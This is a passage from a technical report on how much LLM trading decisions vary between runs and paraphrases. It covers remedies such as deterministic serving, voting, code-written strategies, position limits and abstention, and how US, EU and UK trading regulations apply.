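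Sonnet 5's 94 percent is not directly comparable with Sonnet 4's 82 and 84 percent because the measures differ. Sonnet 5's figure is a modal share, the average share of runs that gave the most common decision, so a two-to-one split over three runs still scores 67 percent. A score of 94 percent corresponds to unanimous decisions in 83 to 91 percent of cases, so Sonnet 5 may be hardly more consistent than Sonnet 4.

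The input an agent gives a tool can matter as much as its choice of tool. In one case, all three Sonnet 5 runs called the same tools in the same order and escalated the problem. Two of them searched the records of earlier fixes and found an entry describing 50 similar cases, but the third searched with a different phrase and found nothing. Similarly, a trading agent could answer BUY in three runs after reading the company's results in only two, and a log of its actions would show perfect agreement.

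### Separating wording from sampling

To measure how much a prompt's wording matters, a researcher has to run several paraphrases several times each. Runs of the same paraphrase differ because of sampling and numerical noise. Any variation between paraphrases beyond what that noise would produce comes from wording.

This invented example gives the percent returns for four paraphrases of one trading prompt, each backtested five times on the same prices.

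| Paraphrase | Five runs | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 10, 7, 1, 8 | 6 | 12.5 |
| B | 11, 14, 5, 8, 12 | 10 | 12.5 |
| C | 6, −1, 7, 2, 1 | 3 | 11.5 |
| D | 9, 3, 13, 10, 10 | 9 | 13.5 |

The sampling variance is 12.5, the average variance within a paraphrase. The four paraphrase means have a variance of 10, but 2.5 of that comes from sampling, because a mean of five runs has a fifth of the sampling variance of a single run. The wording variance is therefore 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. A single run with a randomly chosen paraphrase has a total variance of 7.5 + 12.5 = 20, of which wording accounts for 37.5 percent and sampling for 62.5 percent.

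With only one run of each paraphrase, the variance between paraphrases would average 20, and all of it would look like an effect of wording. This is why the ECB rewording test could not separate the effect of wording from sampling randomness. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of prompt sensitivity, treats its estimate of the wording effect as an upper bound for the same reason.

The variances also show how to divide a fixed number of runs among paraphrases. With w paraphrases and r runs of each, the variance of the average return is 7.5/w + 12.5/(wr).

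| Design (20 runs in total) | Standard error of the average return |
|---|---|
| 1 paraphrase × 20 runs | 2.9 points |
| 4 paraphrases × 5 runs | 1.6 |
| 10 paraphrases × 2 runs | 1.2 |
| 20 paraphrases × 1 run | 1.0 |

Twenty paraphrases run once each give the most precise average, but they can't separate the variance due to wording from the variance due to sampling. Ten paraphrases run twice each can, and their average is nearly as precise. Four paraphrases are too few to estimate the wording effect well. If the estimated variance between four means is 10, its 95 percent interval runs from about 3 to 139. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial that uses simulated scores of learners' English, recommends six to ten. In its example, agreement between repeated runs of one prompt on one model was 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement. The reliability of a single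 score fell to 0.74 when differences between prompts and models also counted as error. Four extra runs raised it only to 0.78, while two prompts on two models, with one run each, raised it to 0.88.

The paraphrases must ask for the same thing. Kishore advises researchers to fix the instructions first, vary only features such as order, role and output format, and have two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent. In Liu's experiment, adding a sentence saying that earlier research had found a real signal raised Opus's rate of positive verdicts from 46 to 61 percent, and adding one saying that such strategies rarely work lowered it to 32 percent. Those sentences add information, so they belong in a test of strategy rather than of wording.

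When an agent chooses between BUY and HOLD, each run gives only one of two answers, so small samples are very noisy. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calculates that sampling alone can add a standard deviation of 5 percentage points to the share of runs choosing one answer with 100 runs per paraphrase, and 22 points with five. A researcher therefore needs many frozen market situations as well as several runs of each paraphrase.

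Noise can also hide a wording effect. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared paraphrases with repeated runs of one prompt for LLMs that grade text. Rewording reduced agreement on all four grading tasks, but the reduction looked smaller when repeated runs already disagreed. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), four older models answered general questions and mathematics problems in seven equivalent wordings, with five samples of each. Two different wordings disagreed more often than two samples of the same wording. The relative size of the wording and sampling effects can also differ between outputs of the same experiment. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 samples each. Repeated sampling accounted for 11 percent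 of the variance in the originality of the ideas and 34 percent in their number. A trading team should therefore measure both effects for its own module and output.

### How published trading studies measure up

Few trading studies come close to these sample sizes. Of the 75 papers in Zhang's audit that tested a trading strategy, 13 reported how many times they repeated one configuration, typically three to five. Language models coded the papers, but a script checked that every supporting quotation was in the paper, and a second blind pass agreed with the first on this field in 89 percent of a sample of 18 papers. Zhang builds and sells research tools in this area.

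Xu and colleagues checked studies for at least three complete runs with a measure of their spread, and for a safeguard against choosing the best configuration on the test data. Of the 16 studies to which the criterion applied, 15 met part of it and none met it in full. The sample was not random, so the result doesn't give a rate for the whole field.

Repeated runs make selection bias worse if researchers can choose which run to report. Xu and colleagues describe a search over four prompts and three memory settings, with five runs of each combination, or 60 backtests. Suppose all twelve combinations are equally good and returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 9 points. The best single backtest will then beat the true average by about 21 points on average. Picking the combination with the best five-run mean still overstates the return by about 6.6 points on average. FinMem, a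 well-known agent, was tested in five trials with a significance test, but its developers had chosen its risk setting by its return in the test period, and the trials could not correct for that choice.

Another audit, *Beyond Agent Architecture* (Yao and Zheng, 2026), coded 30 studies published up to May 2026 for details needed to reproduce a result, but did not count runs. It found usable information on trading costs or turnover in 14 studies, clearly separate test data in 21, and code, prompts or other materials in 18. These figures are provisional, as Zhang notes that a later version of the audit leaves out such counts until its authors have validated them.

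The most thorough repeated testing in finance covers reading text rather than trading. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran each task 50 times at temperature 0 with different seeds on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, all now old. When GPT-4o mini decided whether a sentence was about the future, all 50 runs agreed on 96 percent of sentences. When it sorted statements by the US central bank into five classes, all 50 agreed on only 56 percent. Fleiss' kappa for the second task was still 0.86, usually described as strong agreement.

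Wang and Wang also tested whether the variation distorts research results. They used the lengths of summaries from different runs in 10 million simulated regressions, and 97 percent of the conclusions about statistical significance were correct. They infer that there is little risk of researchers rerunning a model until it gives the result they want. However, Kishore cites a replication of 37 text-labelling tasks in which about 31 percent of hypothesis tests reached a wrong conclusion, depending on the model, prompt and settings. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026), in *Randomness In Large Language Models*, recommend treating every LLM output as a draw from a distribution rather than a fixed measurement.

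Summary length is also an easier case than a trading account with one or two positions, because errors on individual documents largely cancel out in a regression over many documents.

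## What makes the decisions more stable?

A trading module's decisions vary less when software makes more of them instead of the model. Position limits and minimum holding periods apply whatever the model answers, and a strategy the model writes once as code makes the same trades on every run. Voting across repeated calls also helps, but it helps least on days when two actions are nearly tied, which is when runs disagree most. Deterministic serving gives the same answer every time to the same prompt, but a slightly different prompt might still produce a different answer.

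### Exact repeats on a firm's own machines

A firm that runs an open model itself can come close to exact repeats even with ordinary serving software. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested five models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on three financial tasks: answering questions about bank filings, summarizing client information and writing database queries. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times and counted a match only if the whole text was identical. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5 7B on a local machine and Granite 3 8B on IBM's cloud matched every time. On the questions about filings, Llama 3.3 70B matched in 75 percent of runs, Mistral Medium in 56 percent and GPT-OSS-120B in 12.5 percent.

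Khatchadourian and Franco, who work for IBM, the maker of the Granite models, conclude that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters suit all regulated tasks and that the 120-billion-parameter model does not comply. Their evidence does not support such a broad conclusion. The test scores models on whether they repeat their answers, not on whether the answers are correct. The five models also ran on different platforms, so the effect of size cannot be separated from the effect of the serving system.

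Their software also had to keep the model's inputs in a fixed order. A search tool may return the same passages in a different order each time, so they sorted the passages by relevance, section and identifier. A module that searches for news needs the same step. *Replayable Financial Agents* adds that a replay must freeze the data behind the agent's tools and that the software needs a rule for requests that did not occur in the original run.

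In a later test by Khatchadourian, two small local models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, each handled 50 bookkeeping cases eight times with a fixed sequence of four tools. The decisions, text and tool calls were identical across all eight runs of every case that counted. An older Qwen model, also run locally at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, was less consistent on another task, where the software recorded "quarantine" seven times and "auto-fix" once for the same case.

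A repeatable answer can still be arbitrary. Suppose a reasoning model opens its analysis of XYZ with the price trend 40 percent of the time, with the valuation 30 percent and with the risks 30 percent. Opening with the trend always leads it to BUY, and the other two openings always lead it to HOLD. Greedy decoding picks the trend because it is the most likely opening, so it returns BUY on every run, although 60 percent of sampled answers would be HOLD. A small change in wording that made valuation slightly more likely than the trend would turn every BUY into HOLD. The repeatable TradingAgents configuration in the second section may have had the same weakness.

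In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, for the largest planet in ten different wordings, with greedy decoding each time. The original model gave its most common answer to only two of the ten. After they compressed the model, it gave one answer to six of them, but that answer, the sun, was wrong. They warn against judging a model by its stability alone, even though their company develops the compression method.

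In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) describe two looser goals alongside bitwise determinism. Distributional reproducibility means getting the same mix of answers over many runs, and semantic stability means getting the same meaning or decision despite small changes. They argue that a single deterministic answer hides failures, because models that look perfectly reliable on a standard prompt often fail on paraphrases of it.

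They also confuse a deterministic server with deterministic sampling when they claim that determinism destroys a model's ability to express uncertainty. A deterministic server can still sample at temperature 1, as long as each request carries a seed. A firm can send the same prompt with seeds 1 to 25, count how often each action comes up, and get the same 25 answers when it repeats the test.

A live module rarely sends the same prompt twice, because prices change every day. Determinism therefore mainly helps a firm replay a past decision or check that a software update has not changed the answers. Even with determinism, two customers with different cash balances would send different prompts, and they could get different trades when the options are nearly tied.

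### Voting over repeated calls

In a vote, the software sends the same prompt several times and carries out the most common action. This works on any hosted API, including those that no longer accept a temperature setting. If each call returns BUY with probability p and HOLD otherwise, the chance that a majority of k calls, with k odd, returns BUY is

$$P_k = \sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{k-i}$$

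With p = 0.6, a majority of 5 calls picks BUY 68 percent of the time, and a majority of 25 does so about 85 percent. Two separate votes give the same action with probability P_k² + (1 − P_k)², which the table shows for several values of p.

| Chance of BUY on one call | Two single calls agree | Two votes of 5 agree | Two votes of 25 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 60% | 52% | 57% | 74% |
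| 80% | 68% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 82% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated calls works well when the model already leans clearly towards one action, but does almost nothing when the model picks that action in only 52 percent of calls. At 60 percent, two separate votes would need about 160 calls each to agree 99 percent of the time.

The cost grows with the number of calls, but the software can stop as soon as one action has a majority of the planned votes. In a vote of five, stopping early gives the same result as making all five calls, and takes an average of 3.3 calls at p = 0.9 and 4.1 at p = 0.6.

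Real models differ in how much a majority vote over repeated answers would stabilize their decisions. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) ran three models ten times for each simulated survey respondent at temperature 0.2. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means complete agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97, so a vote would hardly have changed their answers. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another, so its most common answer could still change if the ten runs were repeated.

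A decision can become more repeatable without becoming more accurate. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time. If its chance is 60 percent on every question, a majority of 25 calls is right about 85 percent of the time. If it always gets the same 60 percent of the questions right and the rest wrong, 25 calls do no better than one. Two calls per question can distinguish these cases, because both answers would be right on 36 percent of questions in the first case and 60 percent in the second. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) uses this idea to derive upper and lower limits on the accuracy that a vote can add.

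In experiments, majority voting over repeated runs has both raised and lowered accuracy. *Rating Roulette* (2025) compared LLM ratings of text with human judgments. The majority vote of three runs was more accurate than a single run on average, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 it was more accurate than even the best single run. Turning sampling off made the ratings repeatable but less accurate, so it was not a good substitute for voting. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, voting over three identical calls changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. Voting can overrule occasional correct answers as well as wrong ones.

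Trading adds a further difficulty because nobody knows the right answer when the module decides. In the recorded situations that Barton and colleagues replayed, the models' picks were no better than random, and voting among random picks doesn't improve them.

### Spreading the votes over several wordings

A majority vote over repeated calls removes sampling noise but not the effect of the wording. With enough calls, the vote almost always gives the action the model prefers under that prompt, even if the preference is slight. If a paraphrase lowers the chance of BUY from 52 to 48 percent, a vote of several thousand calls changes from BUY to HOLD almost every time, as greedy decoding would.

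Suppose each call returns BUY with probability 0.8 under 60 percent of the reasonable wordings, and with probability 0.3 under the other 40 percent, where the model leans towards HOLD. Averaged over all wordings, the probability of BUY is again 0.6. If two developers each pick one wording at random and take 25 votes, their decisions agree about 52 percent of the time, no more often than two single calls. If each instead makes one call with each of 25 different wordings, their decisions agree about 74 percent of the time for the same number of calls.

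The empirical evidence for this method is weaker than the arithmetic argument for it. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025), a paper on risk assessment, cites earlier work in which averaging over paraphrases of an instruction gave steadier scores than a single prompt. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* also tested votes of three calls under different conditions. Voting raised accuracy by 0.19 to 1.11 points on 30 test items, but on 93 others the effect ranged from a loss of about a point to a small gain, depending on the model.

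Some decisions are already quite stable. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro medical cases with two possible treatments and a statement of the patient's values. The researchers paraphrased each statement ten times at each of five levels, changing from 20 to 100 percent of the words, and ran each version ten times at temperature 1. The decisions rarely changed, and heavier rewording had a negligible effect. They changed sharply only when the researchers reversed the meaning, for example by describing a patient who preferred treatment A as preferring B. A stated preference gives the model a strong reason to choose one option, but mixed prices and headlines often don't.

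A trading team can find out which kind of decision it has by testing several prompt wordings on a few dozen past situations. If the decisions nearly always match across wordings, one wording is enough. The team has to fix the set of paraphrases before it sees any returns, since dropping the ones that lost money would bring back the selection bias described in the previous section.

### Consensus among several models

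Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTTRADE*, apply the idea of agreement to the evidence that feeds a decision. Their system extends the TradingAgents framework. Several LLM agents, such as GPT-4o mini and Grok 4, separately write reports on a company's fundamentals, market data, news and public sentiment. Software breaks the reports into single claims and compares claims from different reports, using

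$$s = \lambda\, s_{\text{sem}} + (1-\lambda)\, e^{-|x-x'|/\sigma}$$

Here s_sem measures how similar the two claims are in meaning, x and x′ are the numbers they contain, and λ and σ are settings. Claims that are similar enough form a group. A group's score combines its support (the share of reports that contain the claim) with the average similarity of its claims. If three of four reports contain the claim that XYZ raised its forecast, the support is 0.75. With an average similarity of 0.9 and equal weights, the score is 0.825. The system passes high-scoring claims to the next agents and gives the other claims less weight.

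The system also uses fixed rules to calculate price trends over 1 to 360 days, and it adds a record of past trades and their results to later prompts. A single trader agent still makes the final decision.

Li and colleagues tested the system on Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in the first quarter of 2024. Adding the consensus step raised the average return from roughly 10 to 26 percent but also raised the maximum drawdown from about 3 to 8 percent. Both grew by a factor of about 2.6 or 2.7, roughly what would happen if the agent had simply held more stock. The large reduction in drawdown that the paper reports is relative to agents that invested the whole account, which lost about 12 percent from peak to low. Adding the record of past trades then reduced the risk somewhat and slightly lowered the return.

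The models' training data may have included prices from early 2024, so the researchers also traded the same three technology companies day by day from 1 January to 18 February 2026. In that test, their system balanced return and risk better than the single models did.

Li and colleagues define "stability" as agreement between the views formed at intermediate stages and the final action. An agent could score perfectly on this measure and still buy in one run and sell in the next. They do not report how often repeated runs of the system made the same trades, so the effect of consensus on run-to-run variation remains unknown. They also concede that the filter can discard correct evidence that appears in only one report. Early news of a fraud or a lost contract may be evidence of this kind.

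### A strategy written as code

Zhang and colleagues also had their models write trading strategies as code. The model receives a description of a strategy and returns a Python function that reads past prices and decides for each day whether to hold the asset or cash. Given the same prices, the function makes the same trades. The model's randomness enters only when it writes the code, instead of every day.

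Their benchmark, *AlphaForgeBench*, used the same six models as the bitcoin test. Of its 903 tasks, 633 came from real sources such as brokers' research reports, and LLMs wrote the other 270. Each model wrote five strategies per task at temperature 0.7, and another five at temperature 0 for each LLM-written task, which made 35,190 strategies across the six models. The team tested the strategies on two cryptocurrencies and five US stocks from 2021 through 2025, with a fee of 0.1 percent per trade. More than 96 percent of each model's strategies for the real tasks ran without errors.

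The main evidence for stability is that each model's average Sharpe ratios at the two temperatures differ by less than 0.008, as noted earlier. These averages hide larger differences. The 270 tasks have three levels: Level 1 gives every rule, Level 2 leaves out details such as thresholds, and Level 3 gives only a goal. The table shows the average Sharpe ratios of three of the models, first at temperature 0 and then at 0.7.

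| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.545 / 0.543 | 0.604 / 0.632 | 0.734 / 0.705 | 0.628 / 0.627 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.561 / 0.559 | 0.401 / 0.406 | 0.329 / 0.304 | 0.430 / 0.424 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.544 / 0.545 | 0.366 / 0.384 | 0.336 / 0.322 | 0.415 / 0.417 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the higher temperature raised the ratio by 0.028 on Level 2 and lowered it by 0.029 on Level 3, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. Temperature made almost no difference on Level 1, where the task is to translate complete rules into code.

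Zhang and colleagues also measured the variation between runs directly. On the real tasks, the Sharpe ratios of the five strategies a model wrote for one task and asset typically had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.06. At 20 percent annual volatility, a standard deviation of 0.04 corresponds to about 0.8 percentage points of annual return. That is far below the 11 to 21 points that the bitcoin test implies for direct trading, although the two experiments covered different assets and periods.

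The standard deviation of 0.06 probably understates the variation on the open-ended Level 3 tasks. If it applied there too, an average over 450 strategies (90 tasks, five runs each) would be accurate to about 0.003, a tenth of Gemini 3 Pro's drop of 0.029. Either temperature has a real effect when the model has to invent the strategy, or the strategies vary much more on those tasks. The researchers note that DeepSeek became less consistent on Level 3 and that Grok's Sharpe ratios ranged from below 0.2 to near 0.7, though part of Grok's spread may come from differences between assets.

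Strategies with similar Sharpe ratios can also make different trades. One might hold bitcoin in spring and another in autumn, with the same result over five years. Unlike the bitcoin test, the benchmark's six performance measures do not compare positions day by day.

*FaVOR* (2026) gives LLMs more freedom by using them to find formulas that predict which stocks will do well. It reports a variance of 0.042 in annual return across ten full runs on the CSI 500, an index of Chinese shares, with the same starting prompt, and calls the variation small. A variance of 0.042 is a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If the paper mislabelled a standard deviation as a variance, the standard deviation would be 4.2 points, which is still similar to the variation between repeated runs in the 56-stock benchmark described earlier.

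Code therefore works best when a person decides the rules and the model only writes them down. If the request is open-ended, the firm gets one strategy at random and keeps it, including any mistakes. But it can read and test the code before using it, which it cannot do with tomorrow's answer from an LLM. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Grok's users might generate several strategies and keep the best performer, but that strategy will look better in the backtest than it really is. A fixed function also ignores news unless the firm feeds it scores from a model, and those scores vary too.

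### Rules outside the model

Firms that want the model to keep choosing trades can limit what its answers do. The code below runs after the model has replied and before an order reaches the broker:

```
if action == "SELL" and days_held < 10 and price > stop_price:
    action = "HOLD"
if action == "BUY":
    room = 0.10 * account_value - position_value
    order_value = max(0, min(order_value, room))
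```

The first rule makes the model hold a position for at least ten days, but lets it sell earlier if the price has fallen to a preset stop. The second caps a position at 10 percent of the account.

The same rules are weaker in a prompt than in code, because an instruction only changes the probabilities of the model's answers. A model that follows a holding rule on 99 percent of days breaks it at least once in about 92 percent of years, while code never breaks it. Prompt instructions did not stop the rapid reversals that Zhang and colleagues reported or shrink the positions in Barton and colleagues' fleet. Zhang and colleagues also blame the instability on the lack of hard limits and tolerance bands, but they did not test either one.

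A minimum holding period mostly reduces fees. With a fee of 0.1 percent, an account that moves entirely into or out of a stock every day pays about 25 percent of its value a year, and one that does so every ten days pays about 2.5 percent. Like monthly trading, a minimum holding period does not bring the returns of two runs closer together. A tolerance band stops small changes in a score from causing trades, and a position cap limits the cost of any disagreement between runs. Firms may also be legally required to keep such limits.

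Checks in code can also catch faulty answers. Khatchadourian and Franco's software compared the totals from the model's database queries with known figures and accepted differences of up to 5 percent. A trading module could compare the model's statements about its cash and positions with the broker's records and reject the order if the two differ.

Using a second model to approve an agent's actions brings back the original problem. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian compared ways to decide whether a banking agent's proposed actions may go ahead. The agent completed more tasks with structural checks alone than with either of two systems in which a model decided whether to allow the actions. The model sometimes repeated the same verdict even though it contradicted the rules the researcher had written for the test. Of 1,080 planned runs, 47 had no known outcome, so Khatchadourian treats the comparison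 as descriptive.

### Doing nothing when the runs disagree

Software can also call the model several times and trade only if the answers agree. Otherwise it abstains, either keeping the current position or asking a person. The usual version requires all the answers to match.

The table compares three rules for a module that either buys or does nothing. It shows how often two separate uses of the same rule give the same result.

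| Chance of BUY on one call | Majority of 5 | All 5 | At least 20 of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 86% | 94% |
| 80% | 89% | 56% | 53% |
| 90% | 98% | 52% | 94% |

Requiring all five calls to agree makes decisions on weak signals more stable, because the module almost never buys on them, but it makes decisions on strong signals less stable. If a single call returns BUY 90 percent of the time, all five do so only 59 percent of the time. Every rule has a tipping point at which the module is equally likely to buy or not. It occurs when a single call's chance of returning BUY is 50 percent for a simple majority, about 87 percent for five out of five, and just below 80 percent for 20 out of 25. Making more calls narrows the unstable range around that point but cannot remove it.

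Abstention turns the module's errors into missed trades instead of unwanted ones. Missed trades usually cost less when the account is in cash, but they may not when it holds a leveraged position in a falling market, so the automatic stop has to keep working while the module abstains. The log should also record abstentions separately from HOLDs that the model chose.

Agreement between repeated runs does not protect against a mistake that every run makes. Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from the records of 48 repeated runs, and the agreement scores stayed perfect. If a news feed fails, five calls may all return BUY even though the day's headline is missing from their prompts. The software has to check separately that the prices and news in the prompt are complete and up to date.

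### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Source of variation it reduces | Cost and remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic serving on own hardware | Numerical differences; sampling, with greedy decoding or fixed seeds; unannounced model changes | 1.04 to 10.3 times the time per token in tests; open models only; wording can still reverse the answer |
| Vote over identical calls | Sampling and numerical differences | Several times the calls; little help near a tie; keeps any bias in the wording |
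| Vote over paraphrases | Wording, sampling and numerical differences | Same number of calls, plus the work of writing equivalent prompts |
| Consensus among models' reports | Dependence on one model's account of the evidence | Several models per topic; may discard correct evidence; no test of repeated runs |
| Strategy written as code | All four sources, once the code is fixed | Review and testing; the choice of strategy still varies; no response to news by itself |
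| Tolerance band | Trades caused by small changes in a score | Later trades; two runs may keep different positions |
| Minimum holding period | Rapid reversals | Slower exits; disagreements last longer |
| Position cap | None, but any disagreement costs less | Smaller profits |
| Abstention when runs disagree | Trades on split answers | Several times the calls; missed trades; moves the tipping point |

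## When can a firm rely on a module that varies?

A firm can reasonably rely on a module that varies when the trades are small and easy to reverse, the firm has measured the variation and records every decision, and software outside the model limits the losses. The main US, EU and UK rules on automated trading require testing, limits, records and people who are responsible for the system, but they do not require the system to give the same output twice. Some of these requirements fit hosted LLMs badly.

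### Banks

A 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on how banks should test and monitor their models until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, issued jointly with two other bank regulators. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not cover LLMs because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

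The guidance is not binding either. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage the risks of generative AI under the expectations that apply to all their activities. The regulators also plan to ask banks how they use AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The request was still at the planning stage in July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

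The guidance covers quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories, so it would probably apply to a fixed momentum strategy that an LLM once wrote as code. Because of the exclusion, it would probably not apply to a module in which the LLM picks a new trade every morning, even though that module is far less predictable.

Even for the models it covers, the guidance does not call for identical outputs. It calls for banks to validate a model, generally before its first use, and to decide what range of performance is acceptable. If results fall outside that range, banks consider adjusting or rebuilding the model. The same approach would suit an LLM module, and banks are free to adopt it.

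### Brokers

The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. It requires US brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually.

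An order for 20 shares of XYZ, worth $2,090, would normally pass such checks. A HOLD produces no order to check. The rule therefore limits the size of a module's orders but not how often its answers change.

The financial controls must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A limit written only in a prompt would hardly qualify, because the model may not follow it and its provider can change the model at any time.

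The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has commented more directly on LLMs. Its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, according to *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report. FINRA suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people check the results. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert lists agents that execute trades among the types that brokers are beginning to explore, and warns that AI agents may lack the predictability that traditional supervision assumes.

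FINRA went further in its report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms say they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The safeguards FINRA suggests for agents include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut them down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. A broker that followed the last suggestion could not run an LLM decision module with live orders. It is unclear whether FINRA also means agents that customers connect to their own accounts, as many Robinhood customers have done.

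### Investment firms in the EU and UK

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, regulates investment firms' trading algorithms as well as the orders those algorithms place. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, it must test the algorithm in a separate environment and get approval from a person designated by senior management. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of trading venues.

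Once the algorithm is running, staff monitor it in real time and receive alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must have a kill function that immediately cancels any or all of its unexecuted orders. Another control disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a staff member switches it back on.

The kill function cancels orders but does not close positions. Two runs of a module might hold opposite positions when the firm stops them, so the firm's shutdown plan has to cover any position the module could hold. RTS 6 requires firms to arrange in advance how they would manage outstanding orders and positions.

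Under one provision, a firm's testing methods must ensure that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". If two trades suit the strategy equally well, the firm can argue that this allows the module to vary between them, because the firm intended it to choose either. That argument would be much weaker for a kind of trade that never came up in testing.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) sets out how the European Securities and Markets Authority interprets these requirements. The briefing is not binding, but several points matter for LLM modules:

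- Having a trader approve each order does not take a system outside the rules if software determined the order's price, size or timing. A system that only informs a trader of an opportunity is outside them, provided that no algorithm executes the trade.
- A material change is any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, and a firm must test again after one. Small recalibrations can add up to a material change.
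- A firm that uses someone else's algorithm is "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules, and must be able to stop trading without the provider's consent.

By ESMA's definition, even rewording a prompt may be a material change, because the tests described earlier found that paraphrases can alter decisions. If the provider replaces the model, that is almost certainly a material change. RTS 6 requires a firm to record who made and who approved each material change to its trading software. A firm whose requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash began going to Gemini 3.6 Flash in October could not name anyone on its staff in that record unless someone had noticed the announcement and approved the change.

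The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU, so firms there have the same duties to test, limit and stop an algorithm. The testing and deployment requirements now appear in *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), part of the Financial Conduct Authority's Handbook.

| | Testing | Limits | Records | Responsible people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance (not binding; excludes LLMs) | Validation, then monitoring | Acceptable range of performance | Model inventory and documentation | Clear roles for development, validation and monitoring |
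| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Review of controls at least once a year | Credit, capital, price and size | Procedures, reviews and certifications | Chief executive certifies the controls |
| RTS 6 (EU and UK) | Before deployment and after substantial updates | Orders, positions and venues; kill function | Orders, trades and material changes | Designated person approves deployment |
| FINRA suggestions on AI | Reliability and accuracy, among others | Narrow access for agents, with none to trading systems | Prompts, outputs, model versions and agent activity | Human review; clear authority to shut agents down |

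### Replay and reconstruction

A firm replays a decision by sending the stored prompt to the same model and checking whether it returns the same action. The firm reconstructs a decision by working out from its records what the module received and returned, which model and settings it used, and what the software did next.

RTS 6 uses "replay" in a different sense. A firm's surveillance system must be able to replay past order and transaction data so that staff can look for signs of market manipulation. The system can do this even if the algorithm would not send the same orders again. The logs that FINRA suggests are also meant for reconstructing what happened.

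Suppose the 20 shares of XYZ lose money and the account's owner complains. The log shows that the prompt contained a headline about a higher sales forecast, that the model returned BUY, and that the order was within the account's limits. It also shows if the headline was false or the cash balance was out of date, but not whether the headline caused the purchase. The model's one-sentence reason is weak evidence of the cause, because it is also generated text. To find the cause, the firm would have to run the prompt many times both with and without the headline.

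A firm can test whether a trade was typical of a hosted model, even though no single answer is certain to repeat. If it sends the original prompt 100 times and gets BUY 97 times, the purchase was typical of the module. If it gets BUY only 3 times, the purchase was a rare draw, and the true chance of BUY is probably between about 0.6 and 8.5 percent. An exact replay would return BUY in both cases, so it could not distinguish them. The firm can run the repeated test only while the provider still offers the model, so it should do so soon after any trade it may have to defend.

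Exact replay can expose a false record, because the replay will often fail to match if someone has altered the stored prompt or answer. A firm that cannot replay its decisions has to protect the log in other ways, for example by immediately copying each entry to a system that the trading staff cannot edit.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. If each prompt and its answer together took up 20 kilobytes, the 7.5 million model calls in the first fleet that Barton and colleagues studied would fill about 150 gigabytes, less than many laptops can hold.

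Rerunning stored prompts can also reveal changes that a provider did not announce. Suppose a firm sends the same 200 past prompts every week, and on average 90 percent of the new answers match the stored ones. The standard error of that share is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. A week with less than about 86 percent agreement is a good reason to stop and retest the module. That threshold would give roughly one false alarm a year. Detecting smaller changes at the same false alarm rate would take more prompts.

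### Should unrepeatable decisions control money?

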